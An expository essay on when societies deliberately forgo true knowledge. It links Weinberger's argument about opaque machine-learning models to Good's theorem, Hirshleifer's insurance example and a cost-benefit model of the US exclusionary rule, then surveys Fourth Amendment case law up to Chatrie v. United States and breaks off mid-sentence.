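# Giving up knowledge for social reasons: excluded evidence, review boards and opaque machine results

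## The argument that some knowledge should be given up

Forgoing knowledge means choosing not to acquire, or not to use, information that is probably true and useful. Societies sometimes do this by rule. An American judge can keep a jury from hearing about a gun that police found in an unlawful search, though nobody doubts the gun was there. A university committee can block a proposed medical study that would hurt its subjects, even if doctors would have learned from it.

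In April 2017 the American writer David Weinberger set rules of this kind beside a newer problem. Machine learning, in which a program works out from examples its own way of predicting or sorting things, was producing accurate results that nobody could explain. Weinberger, a former philosophy professor and long-time affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, asked in a Wired essay, *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, what such results do to the old idea of knowledge. One possible response was to refuse some of them. Josh Clark (2017), in a post under the same title, quoted the passages that carry the argument, which goes like this:

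1. Since Plato, knowing something has meant holding a true belief and being able to justify it.
2. Machine-learning models now reach conclusions whose justification no person can follow.
3. People could stop relying on such models. That would keep the old idea of knowledge intact, at the price of giving up some knowledge.
4. Giving up knowledge is nothing strange, since courts and research institutions do it already.

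### What a justification adds

A justification is the grounds that make a belief more than a lucky guess. Weinberger had discussed the classic example a year earlier in a column, *Justifying knowledge* (2016). In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates compares a man who knows the road to the town of Larisa with a man who has never been there but happens to be right about the road. Either man will get you to Larisa. Meno protests that the lucky one might be wrong about the next set of directions, and Socrates answers that as long as he is right, he is just as good a guide. A justification therefore adds little to a single successful trip. It matters when someone has to decide whether to trust the guide again, or when two guides disagree. Weinberger's column focused on disagreement. He wrote that once people want knowledge in order to act, they spend much of their time arguing about each other's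 justifications, and he thought this was good for them.

The history in the first step is doubtful. Textbooks such as OpenStax's *Knowledge* credit Plato with defining knowledge as justified true belief, but another introduction, also called *Knowledge*, points out that Plato examined this definition in the *Theaetetus* and rejected it. Weinberger himself later wrote, in *Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2024), that Socrates wanted people to understand their justifications, not just recite them. This correction doesn't weaken the argument. If anything, it sets a stricter standard for machines, because a printout of reasons that nobody understands wouldn't be enough either.

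### What makes a model opaque

A computer model is opaque when no person can follow how it gets from input to output in terms that explain the result. The usual example is a neural network, a web of simple units called nodes that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node raises or lowers the next one's value. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples. Weinberger's Aeon essay *Our world is a black box* uses the example of recognising handwritten digits, where a roughly vertical line of inked pixels counts towards "1" and against "3".

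A person can follow that much, but it gets harder when nodes feed other nodes. An invented network might score patients for a disease from two facts, fever and rash. Node 1 counts a fever as +1 and a rash as −1, and node 2 does the opposite. Each node passes on its total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of the two nodes' outputs.

| Fever | Rash | Node 1 passes on | Node 2 passes on | Score |
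| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose either fever or a rash points to a disease, but the two together do not. Fever then raises the score of a patient without a rash and lowers the score of a patient with one, so no single weight for fever works for every patient. A doctor can still put this rule into words because it has only two inputs. Deep Patient, a system from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that Weinberger describes in his book *Everyday Chaos* (2019), used five hundred factors for each of about 700,000 patients. It was unusually good at identifying people at risk of schizophrenia, which doctors find extremely hard to predict. A factor might count only in combination with certain others, and the combinations might vary from patient to patient. People might not see the pattern even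 if somebody pointed it out.

Nothing in such a network has to be secret, since its owner can print out every weight. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. Weinberger's argument is about the first kind. A court order could force the disclosure of a proprietary model, but it couldn't make an overly complicated one understandable.

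Opacity also comes in degrees. *Everyday Chaos* describes a test that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed at Oxford, in which someone resubmits an application with one item changed, such as the applicant's race, to see whether the outcome changes. In the fever network, this test would show that fever raised one patient's score and lowered the next patient's. Weinberger thought the test was useful but offered a very thin explanation.

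Tim O'Reilly, the founder of O'Reilly Media, answered the worry about opaque machine results by saying that he doesn't know how he catches a ball, either. In his reply, the KMWorld column *Deep learning and ignorance*, Weinberger concedes that most of what anyone knows rests on sources they have forgotten. He couldn't say, for example, where he had read that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* in 1599. But if the date mattered, somebody could trace it back through its sources and check it. With some deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, nobody can do the equivalent, however much depends on the answer.

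The reply is stronger when the result is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a person caught the ball or a program won its game of Go. In hiring, which was Weinberger's own example of a worrying case, nobody can be sure that the program made the right choice, so being unable to check its reasoning matters more.

### Refusing some results and relying on others

Weinberger offered the retreat in the third step as one possible reaction and did not recommend it in every case. He supported it with three brief examples. Courts forbid some evidence because allowing it would give police a motive to gather evidence illegally. Review boards, which must approve research on people before it begins, hold back otherwise worthy projects that might harm the subjects. Lenders in the United States are not allowed to act on certain predictions about race or religion, even accurate ones.

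He expected societies to keep forbidding machine justifications where the harm to society was too great, and to rely on them more and more everywhere else. He called the machines' way of justifying a conclusion alien, but said that this didn't make it wrong and that the machines might be closer to the truth than people can get.

Weinberger had made the case for refusal more bluntly six months earlier, in the column *When we don't want to know* (October 2016). He argued that the fullest knowledge is sometimes not the best knowledge to act on, and that part of a government's job is to regulate which knowledge people may use.

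After 2017 Weinberger's writing leans the other way. In January 2018 he published a Wired op-ed against making AI "artificially stupid" for the sake of transparency, going by the title in the Berkman Klein Center's notice (2018). Quartz, in *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, reported his argument from a Medium post that simplifying a model until people can follow it throws away the complexity that made it worth using. He would rather have the public decide what a system should aim at, such as speed or safety in a self-driving car, and judge the system as a whole by that. Regulators could do this without knowing how the network works inside. In March 2018, in *Knowledge is a tool*, he announced that he had become a pragmatist, someone who thinks of knowledge as a tool for getting things done, a view that makes a missing explanation less troubling.

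*Everyday Chaos* collects older cases of people relying on what they couldn't explain. People took aspirin, at first as willow bark, for thousands of years before anyone understood why it worked. From 1949 the US Army Corps of Engineers simulated floods by running water through a two-hundred-acre scale model of the Mississippi basin. According to the book, the model helped prevent $65 million of damage in Omaha in 1952, and its builders never needed a complete theory of the river. Weinberger predicted that people would similarly accept opaque systems with good track records, and would demand better odds when the advice was riskier or more inconvenient. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of an excerpt (2019), this means giving up the insistence on always understanding how things happen. The 2017 essay had opened with the same idea, as Weinberger's blog post announcing it, *Alien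 knowledge* (2017), shows, but it then considered the reverse, in which people keep the understanding and give up the knowledge.

The Aeon essay presents opacity either as a drawback people accept in exchange for useful predictions or as a truth about a world too complex for the rules people like. Weinberger was drawn to the idea that the world itself is the black box. He wrote in a November 2021 blog post that about a dozen people had read drafts and none of them entirely agreed with it. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) goes further and asks readers to honor what can't be explained. He still supported making models easier to interpret, mainly because it helps people find bias.

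He also still supported social limits. In a Publishers Weekly interview (2019), he imagined a system advising a bank to lend only to rich men. His remedy was to set the system to accept more risk, so that other people could get loans. This differs from refusing the system's results, and it lets the bank keep using a model it can't explain.

### Acquiring and using, reliability and harm

The comparison with courts and review boards covers two different acts. People can refuse to acquire information, by not running an experiment or not building a model. They can also refuse to use information they already have, without having to stop believing it. For example, a judge can exclude a gun from evidence and still be certain that it exists. According to *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), legal evidence has to meet strong standards in addition to whatever makes a claim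 rational to believe.

The reasons for refusing information also differ. People may refuse it for a reliability reason, because it may be false, or for a social reason, because of what acquiring or using it does, even if it is true. If the objection would remain even if the information were guaranteed to be correct, the reason is social; if the objection would disappear, the reason is reliability.

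| | Refusing to acquire | Refusing to use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reliability reason** | A clinic doesn't offer a test that gives mostly false alarms | A nurse ignores a reading from a broken thermometer |
| **Social reason** | A review board stops a study that would harm its subjects | A court excludes evidence from an unlawful search |

Weinberger's two precedents both rest on social reasons, but they apply at different stages because the harms occur at different times. A review board has to act before a study starts, because the study can injure people while it is running. A court excludes evidence it already has, partly to deter police from acquiring evidence in the same way.

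Much of the worry about machines in the 2017 essay concerns systems that get people wrong. Clark's post repeats two of the essay's examples. A bail assessment system released hardened white criminals and kept African Americans with lesser records in jail, because it had learned from biased human decisions. A CIA system for choosing drone targets suggested a well-known Al Jazeera journalist, because its makers had trained it on a tiny set of known terrorists. We can justify rejecting wrong answers without precedents from the law of evidence, and those precedents don't strengthen the case for rejecting them.

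Bias can be both a reliability reason and a social reason for giving up a result, so the two are easy to confuse. In the blog post *Indistinguishable from prejudice* (May 2017), Weinberger warned that when results are inexplicable, people may be unable to tell whether they rest on bias. If bias makes the results false, the objection is about reliability. But a model can also predict accurately because it has picked up an existing injustice, and then the only objection is social.

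In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that the opacity problem involves values other than truth and accuracy, beginning with the decision to accept a model at all. Weinberger's remark about riskier treatments illustrates this, since how sure a patient needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. So the stakes affect reliability reasons as well. I think the distinction still holds, because certainty about the answer would remove the demand for better odds but not the objection to an unlawful search.

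The precedents leave a gap in the argument. With courts and review boards, the harm comes from how people get the information: police search unlawfully, or researchers injure their subjects. An accurate opaque result can be produced without anyone doing such things. The motive in the third step, keeping knowledge as it has been since Plato, doesn't by itself show that anyone is worse off. Anyone who wants to refuse such results for social reasons would have to show whom their use hurts, and how. The lending rules are a closer precedent because they concern harm from use: an applicant with a good record loses a loan because of a group's record.

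## Why a society can gain by refusing true information

A person has no reason to turn down free information if they decide alone and nobody else reacts to their choice. The British statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, in a three-page note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Anyone who argues for giving up knowledge has to explain why Good's proof doesn't apply.

Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse you might bet on has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given the jockey plus everything else you know about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it was unclear why you should base your bet on the one that uses more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer to before Good.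 The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

### Good's theorem

Write u for utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is for the chooser. Write x for whatever the chooser would observe, and E for an average weighted by probability. Then:

E[max over acts of E(u given x)] ≥ max over acts of E(u)

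On the right, the chooser picks the act with the best average without looking first. On the left, the chooser looks and then picks the best act given what they see, and E averages over everything they might see.

Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, works through the proof using the choice between taking an umbrella on a mountain trip and leaving it at home.

| | Rain | No rain |
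| --- | --- | --- |
| **Take the umbrella** | 3 | −1 |
| **Leave it** | 0 | 0 |

The chance of rain is 20%, so taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average. Leaving it is worth 0, so the hiker leaves it. The hiker could instead check a barometer first. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and taking the umbrella is worth 2.8. If it hasn't, the chance is 15% and taking the umbrella is worth −0.4, so the hiker still does better without it. For these chances to average 20%, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. Checking it is therefore worth 2.8 ÷ 16, or 0.175, on average, compared with 0 for not checking.

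A hiker who has checked the barometer can still ignore it, and she would then do exactly as well on average as if she hadn't checked. So checking can't leave her worse off on average, and it leaves her better off if some reading would change her mind. Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that this holds because an average of maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The particular utilities don't matter, and Schurz points out that the proof would go through even under a dictator who punished people for carrying umbrellas in the rain.

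### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort, and that it changes neither the facts nor the value of the acts. Schwarz's simplest counterexample is a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A plot summary that names the villain would spoil the novel and make the biography the better choice, so the reader is right to avoid the summary even though it is free and accurate.

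Wheeler describes the traditional reply among Bayesians, who hold that rational people revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. According to this reply, the crime novel isn't an exception to Good's theorem, because the plot summary had a hidden drawback that the calculation should include.

The hidden harm of information that matters most for public rules is other people's reaction. A poker player who secretly sees the next card can only gain, but if everyone at the table knows she has seen it, they stop betting against her, and she may end up worse off than if she hadn't looked. Game theorists had long remarked that giving one player extra information can lower that player's payoff. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that they were comparing two different games. When the situations with and without the extra information are both part of one larger game,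 and only one player's information improves, that player can't end up worse off. The poker player's loss therefore comes from the others knowing that she has seen the card.

A court can't keep secret what kinds of evidence it uses, so police find out and act accordingly. The hiker doesn't have this problem, because reading the barometer doesn't affect the rain.

### A forecast that leaves everyone worse off

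The economist Jack Hirshleifer found a case where a whole community would do better without a piece of true information, though nobody in it does anything wrong. In an invented example, one farmer will harvest 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, and a second farmer will do the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Each farmer would rather have 50 sacks for certain than gamble on 100 or nothing, so in spring they insure each other by agreeing to share whatever grows.

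Now suppose a perfect forecast comes out before the farmers have agreed to share. The farmer whose field will do well then has no reason to agree. The total harvest is still 100 sacks, but before the forecast each farmer faces a coin toss instead of a sure 50 sacks, so both would vote to keep the forecast secret.

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagined people trading claims to corn rather than insurance policies, with each claim valid in only one state of the world. News about the state before they traded would expose them to an added gamble, which he called a distributive risk. He concluded that people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

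He also showed how far private and public gains from information can differ. In his numerical example, everyone owns the same claims. A single trader who secretly learns which state will occur can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, which raises that trader's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns at once, prices adjust, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. The lone trader's profit comes from the others, so people may spend money on finding out things that do the group little good. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. Several owners might still pay for the race together if each is sure of winning.

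The forecast does the farmers no harm if they have already made their agreement when it arrives. Its effect also depends on whether anyone can use it. Hirshleifer's traders could only swap what they had, but farmers who can still decide what to plant would grow more corn with a forecast, and he accepted that this gain would have to be weighed against the distributive risk. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models both effects. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to insure one another, so even free and exact information does harm where insurance is the better protection.

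### Searches that police would not otherwise make

The exclusionary rule, which bars courts from using unlawfully obtained evidence, affects people's behaviour more directly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police in a city make 400 unlawful searches a year if courts admit what they find, and that one search in ten uncovers a crime and leads to a conviction. If courts exclude the evidence, police make only 100 such searches, and none leads to a conviction. Let v be the value of a conviction and h the harm a search does to the people searched.

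| | Unlawful searches | Convictions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Courts admit the evidence** | 400 | 40 | 40v − 400h |
| **Courts exclude the evidence** | 100 | 0 | −100h |

Exclusion is better when −100h is greater than 40v − 400h, which means v is below 7.5h. If a conviction is worth five times the harm of a search, the total is −200h with the evidence admitted and −100h with it excluded, so society gains by refusing to use evidence that everybody knows is true. If a conviction is worth eight times the harm, the totals are −80h and −100h, so admitting the evidence is better.

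The figure of 7.5 is the share of searches that the rule prevents (75%) divided by the share that find a crime (10%). If the rule prevented only 10% of searches, it would be worth having only if v were below h. If it prevented none, exclusion would come to −400h, which is 40v worse than admitting the evidence, however small v is. The case for exclusion is also weaker when searches find crimes more often. If half of all unlawful searches found a crime, the same 75% fall would justify exclusion only if v were below 1.5h.

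The table understates the case for exclusion in one respect, because police who have to get a warrant will still catch some of the 40 criminals lawfully. If lawful searches lead to ten convictions, and we ignore any harm from those searches, the break-even point rises from 7.5h to 10h.

The fall from 400 searches to 100 is the assumption most open to doubt. Cicchini, in *An economics perspective on the exclusionary rule and deterrence*, treats a police officer as economists treat a rational criminal. Exclusion deters the officer only if the chance that a court will suppress the evidence, multiplied by the officer's loss from a failed conviction, exceeds the benefit of searching. An officer who only wants to seize drugs or frighten someone loses little when a judge throws out the evidence. As *The Exclusionary Rule Cases* notes, the US Supreme Court accepted in *Terry v. Ohio* that the rule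 is powerless where police have no interest in a conviction.

Exclusion might even increase searches. In the model in *The Effects of the Fourth Amendment* (Mialon and Mialon, 2008), exclusion makes each search less likely to end in a conviction, which gives police less reason to search, but it also increases crime, which gives them more. Either effect can be larger. *The Exclusionary Rule Revisited* (2022) also finds that more exclusion can lead to more searches. It adds that police may harass suspects instead of searching them legally, so lawmakers who overlook this will exclude evidence too often. These effects are hard to measure. *Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (1970) found little support for deterrence but couldn't rule it out.

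### Why the rule has to bind in advance

Suppose exclusion works as intended and police make only 100 unlawful searches, ten of which find evidence of a crime. By the time any of these ten cases reaches a judge, the search has already done its harm, so admitting the evidence gains v and does no further harm. If judges admitted the evidence in all ten, the year's total would be 10v − 100h, which is better than the −100h from following the rule.

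Good's theorem also covers evidence already in hand. Torsell explains that critics could object that Good had justified gathering new evidence but not using evidence people already have. Good answered that people can treat existing evidence as a record, and that consulting the record is itself a free observation. If we ignore the effect on future searches, a judge with the gun on the table is in the same position as the hiker with a barometer on the wall.

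But police made only 100 searches because they expected judges to exclude the evidence. If judges admit evidence whenever that looks better, police will come to expect this and go back to making 400. A court can get 10v − 100h only by surprising them. So the rule has to be set before the search, and judges have to follow it even when that looks wasteful.

Lawmakers can still write exceptions. If a murder conviction is worth more than 7.5h and a conviction for drug possession is worth less, a rule could admit unlawfully obtained evidence in murder cases and exclude it in drug cases. Police would know this and would keep searching unlawfully in murder investigations, a drawback that is included in the model. The model does not support letting a judge wait to see what the police found before deciding whether to admit it.

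Binding rules are hard to defend in public. When a court excludes a gun from evidence and a guilty person goes free, newspapers can name that person, but the households spared the 300 searches don't know that the rule protected them.

### Integrity and rights

Some arguments for exclusion don't rely on deterrence. Dripps (2010) reports in *The "New" Exclusionary Rule Debate* that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Herring v. United States* challenged the Supreme Court's familiar cost-benefit approach. Ginsburg thought exclusion also protected the court's integrity by keeping judges from becoming partners in official lawlessness, and assured the public that the government would not profit from breaking the law.

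Other defenders focus on the person the police wronged. If the police had obeyed the law, they wouldn't have the evidence, so excluding it puts the accused back where he would have been. Like the argument from integrity, this argument would support exclusion even if police went on making 400 unlawful searches a year.

In the example, though, police find nothing in 360 of the 400 searches. Those 360 people suffer the same harm as the other people searched, but a court has no evidence to exclude. The exclusionary rule benefits them only if it deters police from searching them in the first place.

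People who argue from rights also object to weighing harms against benefits in this way. When the legal scholar Orin Kerr used a numerical example to explain when a search is reasonable, the Cato Institute published a commentary objecting that a small change in the numbers would let police search every house. If they were looking for a terrorist instead of the stolen necklace in Kerr's example, the value of finding him would be high enough to outweigh the harm of all those searches. The objection also applies to the invented city, where the 400 unlawful searches count as a net benefit once v is above 10h.

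Refusing to do the sum leaves no limit on what a court may have to give up by excluding evidence. If it must never use unlawfully obtained evidence, then it can't use it even against a serial killer, and losing 40 convictions is no stronger an objection than losing one. Someone who finds this too strict can give integrity a finite weight, i, equal to the damage to the court each time it convicts someone on unlawful evidence. The net value of admitting the evidence is then 40v − 400h − 40i, and exclusion is better when v is below 7.5h + i. If exclusion doesn't reduce searches at all, it is better only when v is below i. Defenders of integrity would then have to show that a conviction on unlawful evidence does more damage than it is worth, which is easier to believe for shoplifting than for murder.

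### Ways of choosing not to know

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel call the wider phenomenon deliberate ignorance, which they define as "the conscious individual or collective choice not to seek or use information" (quoted in Kornhauser, *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*).

Teichman, Talley and colleagues, in *Institutions Promoting or Countering Deliberate Ignorance*, sort the methods by how far the information gets.

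| Method | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never create the information, or destroy it | A firm collects no data on race | Nobody can use it for any other purpose |
| Keep it away from the person deciding | An orchestra holds auditions behind a screen | It may leak |
| Tell the person deciding to ignore it | A judge tells jurors to disregard testimony they have heard | People often can't |

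Teichman and colleagues cite research showing that judges and jurors often fail to ignore relevant information, though they do manage it in some settings. Keeping information from people is therefore safer than asking them to ignore it. This isn't always possible, because somebody usually has to look at the evidence to decide whether to exclude it. How much they have to see depends on the rule. Risinger (2010), in *Inquiry, Relevance, Rules of Exclusion, and Evidentiary Reform*, gives the example of a rule against considering anything in writing, which a judge could apply to a document without reading it.

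Some members of a group may know what others don't, and Kornhauser treats this as a question of how the group distributes information. In Kornhauser's drug trial example, the experimenter keeps doctors, patients and data analysts from learning who received the drug. Similarly, the police and judge in a criminal trial may know about the gun when the jury doesn't.

The purposes vary as much as the methods. Kornhauser imagines a woman whose relative has Huntington's disease and who spares herself by not finding out whether she carries the gene. The drug trial hides information for a reliability reason, to get a more accurate result. Laws that tell employers to disregard an applicant's sex or race are meant to make hiring fairer. Schurz argues that such laws need not conflict with using all the evidence, because an employer who knows the qualities that directly affect job performance learns nothing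 more about it from the applicant's sex. The exclusionary rule, when used as a deterrent, is meant to change what other people do.

In Imperfect Cognitions' *Interview with Ralph Hertwig on Biases* (2016), Hertwig said that each kind of deliberate ignorance had to be judged on its own merits, since people also use it to escape responsibility or legal liability. This often harms someone else. A sperm donor and a clinic may both want the donor's name deleted, but the child may one day want to know it. Germany therefore requires clinics to report donors to a national registry, which keeps the records for 110 years.

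### Whose behaviour a ban would change

A hospital with an accurate but opaque model seems to be in the hiker's position. Its doctors can ignore the model's answer, so by Good's theorem they should expect to do at least as well with the model as without it. Banning the model loses the value of every correct answer that would have changed a decision. The ban is a net gain only if it prevents harm that outweighs this loss.

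A ban on opaque models could benefit society by changing what developers build. If hospitals could buy only models that doctors can follow, companies would have a reason to make those models accurate. A ban could also discourage firms from collecting private records to train models that nobody is allowed to use. In insurance, it could protect an arrangement like the farmers' agreement, because the healthy would have little reason to share costs with the sick if insurers could predict exactly who would fall ill. It could also stop the person using the model from doing harm directly, as the lending rules do. Banning certain uses of accurate predictions, whether or not anyone could explain them, would achieve most of these benefits just as well.

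If a ban did none of these things, it would be like excluding evidence while police went on making 400 searches, because society would lose the value of the information without reducing the harm. As with the exclusionary rule in the search example, anyone proposing to ban opaque results therefore has to explain whose behaviour the ban would change and whether preventing the resulting harm would be worth more than the correct answers given up.

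## Excluding illegally obtained evidence from trials

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. Before issuing one, a magistrate (a judicial officer) must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is in the place to be searched. The amendment does not specify what courts should do with evidence that police obtained by breaking these rules. Judges created the exclusionary rule to keep such evidence out of trials. They have since changed their reasons for the rule, and the newer reasons have made it much narrower.

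### From the search to the ruling

A defendant who wants to keep evidence out of a trial files a motion to suppress it. A judge usually hears the motion before the trial and without a jury, and the officers testify about what they did.

To have evidence excluded, a defendant must show that the search violated his own rights. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), a private investigator working with tax agents had taken a banker's briefcase and let the agents photograph the papers inside. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the resulting evidence against one of the bank's customers because the briefcase didn't belong to the customer. This decision is hard to explain if the rule exists mainly to keep courts from taking part in illegal conduct.

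The judge then decides whether the police carried out a search and, if they did, whether it was reasonable. If it wasn't, the judge works out which evidence came from it. This includes derivative evidence, also called fruit of the poisonous tree, which police found only because of an earlier unlawful act. The idea goes back to *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal agents had taken a company's papers illegally, and a court made them return the papers. But the government had kept copies and used them to subpoena the originals. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to let it benefit indirectly from the illegal seizure. He added that the facts in the papers hadn't become "sacred and inaccessible", and that the government could still prove them if it learned them from another source.

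If the defendant gets evidence suppressed, prosecutors can't use it to prove his guilt at trial. They can still try him with whatever other evidence they have, and if he testifies, they can use the suppressed evidence to contradict him. But when the suppressed evidence is the drugs he is accused of possessing, they usually have no other evidence and drop the charge.

### Four exceptions

Prosecutors can still use the evidence if one of four exceptions applies.

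| Exception | What prosecutors have to show | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Independent source** | Police also got the evidence by a lawful route | *Murray v. United States* (1988): agents broke into a warehouse and saw marijuana, then applied for a warrant without mentioning it |
| **Inevitable discovery** | Police would have found the evidence lawfully anyway | *Nix v. Williams* (1984): a suspect whom police had improperly questioned led them to a body that 200 volunteers were already looking for |
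| **Attenuation** | The connection between the unlawful act and the evidence is weak | *Utah v. Strieff* (2016): an officer unlawfully stopped a man, learned of a warrant for his arrest, searched him and found drugs |
| **Good faith** | The officers could reasonably believe that they were obeying the law | *United States v. Leon* (1984): police relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued |

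The independent-source and inevitable-discovery exceptions are meant to leave police where they would have been if they had obeyed the law. Police who would have had the evidence anyway gain nothing from an unlawful search, so admitting the evidence shouldn't encourage one. In *Murray*, the agents could use the marijuana only if they would have applied for the warrant without having seen it. Inevitable discovery requires prosecutors to guess about events that never happened, after the evidence has already turned up. The majority in *Nix* required them to show only that a lawful discovery was more likely than not. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, wanted clear and convincing proof.

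To assess attenuation, judges consider how much time passed between the misconduct and the discovery of the evidence, whether anything important happened in between, and how flagrant the misconduct was. Only minutes passed in *Strieff*, but the majority thought the existing arrest warrant broke the connection and that the officer had made an honest mistake. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the decision gives officers a reason to stop people unlawfully. Many Americans have a warrant out for something like an unpaid traffic fine, and if an officer unlawfully stops one of them, prosecutors can now use whatever the search turns up.

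The good-faith exception applies even when police could have obtained the evidence only through an invalid warrant. It grew out of a change in the courts' reasons for excluding illegally obtained evidence.

### How deterrence became the main reason

Police and a US marshal entered Fremont Weeks's home in Kansas City without a warrant and took his letters, which prosecutors used to convict him of sending lottery tickets through the mail. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the trial judge should have returned the letters when Weeks asked for them. The justices reasoned that the Fourth Amendment would be worthless to him if the government could keep and use what it had taken, and that courts shouldn't approve such conduct through their judgments. They didn't try to predict how police would react.

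*Weeks* applied only to federal prosecutions. *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961) extended the rule to the states. In that case, Cleveland police looking for a bombing suspect had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house and found obscene books and pictures. *The Effects of the Exclusionary Rule*, a 1982 study by the US Justice Department's research branch, the National Institute of Justice, notes that the justices in *Mapp* relied on both deterrence and the integrity of the courts, but that by then judges and scholars paid little attention to integrity.

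*United States v. Calandra* (1974) shows how justifying the exclusionary rule by deterrence narrows it. Agents with a warrant to look for gambling records had taken other papers from John Calandra's business, and a grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, wanted to question him about them. A lower court had held the search unlawful, but the Supreme Court said he had to answer anyway. It described the rule as a remedy judges had created to deter police, not a personal right of the person searched. The Court reasoned that police already knew they couldn't use such papers at trial, so keeping the papers from a grand jury as well would add little deterrence and would disrupt the grand jury's work.

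A court can repeat this argument whenever someone wants to use the evidence outside a criminal trial. The Supreme Court has used it to admit unlawfully obtained evidence in civil tax cases, deportation hearings and parole hearings. Each decision may well have reduced deterrence only a little, but the reductions add up. An officer who can't get a conviction may be content to see the suspect deported or sent back to prison for violating parole.

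In *Leon*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the trial itself. Police in Burbank, California, had taken an informant's tip and their own surveillance notes to a judge, who issued a warrant. The officers found large quantities of drugs, but another judge later decided that the application hadn't established probable cause. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that the first judge had made the mistake and the officers had done what the law required, so excluding the drugs wouldn't deter police misconduct. He also argued that judges didn't need deterring, because they have no stake in getting convictions.

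*Herring v. United States* (2009) went further, because police staff had made the mistake. An Alabama officer asked whether Bennie Herring had any outstanding warrants, and a clerk in the next county found one in the computer. The county had withdrawn it five months earlier without updating the record. By the time the clerk noticed, a few minutes later, officers had arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, admitted both. He held that police misconduct must be deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and blameworthy enough for that deterrence to justify the harm to the justice system. Careless record-keeping didn't meet this standard, though exclusion can deter carelessness too, since a police department that loses cases over bad records has a reason to keep better ones.

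With deterrence as the main reason, the case for the American rule now depends much more on evidence about its effects.

### Chatrie v. United States

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) shows how these steps fit together. In May 2019 a gunman stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and surveillance footage suggested he was talking on a cell phone as he arrived, but the police learned nothing else about him.

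In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. Google was then storing a record called Location History for users who had turned it on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes and could place it within 20 metres. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and narrowed down the phones in three steps:

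1. Google supplied an hour of location data, without names, for 19 users inside the circle.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of data, including where they had been outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and went towards a residential area straight afterwards. He moved to suppress the location data and everything the police found because of it. According to Justice Samuel Alito, this derivative evidence could include a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands bearing the teller's signature, and a confession.

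The trial judge ruled in 2022 that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. Few people in the circle had any connection to the robbery, and the police themselves had chosen whose data to examine more closely. But the judge admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, and Chatrie pleaded guilty while keeping his right to appeal.

A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held that the police hadn't carried out a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location with Google. When the full court reheard the case in 2025, its judges split seven to seven on that question and upheld the trial judge's decision in a single sentence. Most of the judges thought the good-faith exception applied either way. Chief Judge Albert Diaz explained that no court had ruled on whether geofence warrants were legal when the detective applied for this one,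 so the detective relied on his experience (quoted in EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered*).

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining the location data was a search. Justice Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know in advance what they will find, and quoted an older decision on searches: "In law it is good or bad when it starts." Under the same principle, a judge can't excuse a search because it caught a robber.

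The justices did not decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable, and they had declined from the outset to consider the good-faith exception. They sent both questions back to the Fourth Circuit. Alito complained in his dissent that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome. To defeat the exception, he wrote, Chatrie would have to show one of four things about the warrant:

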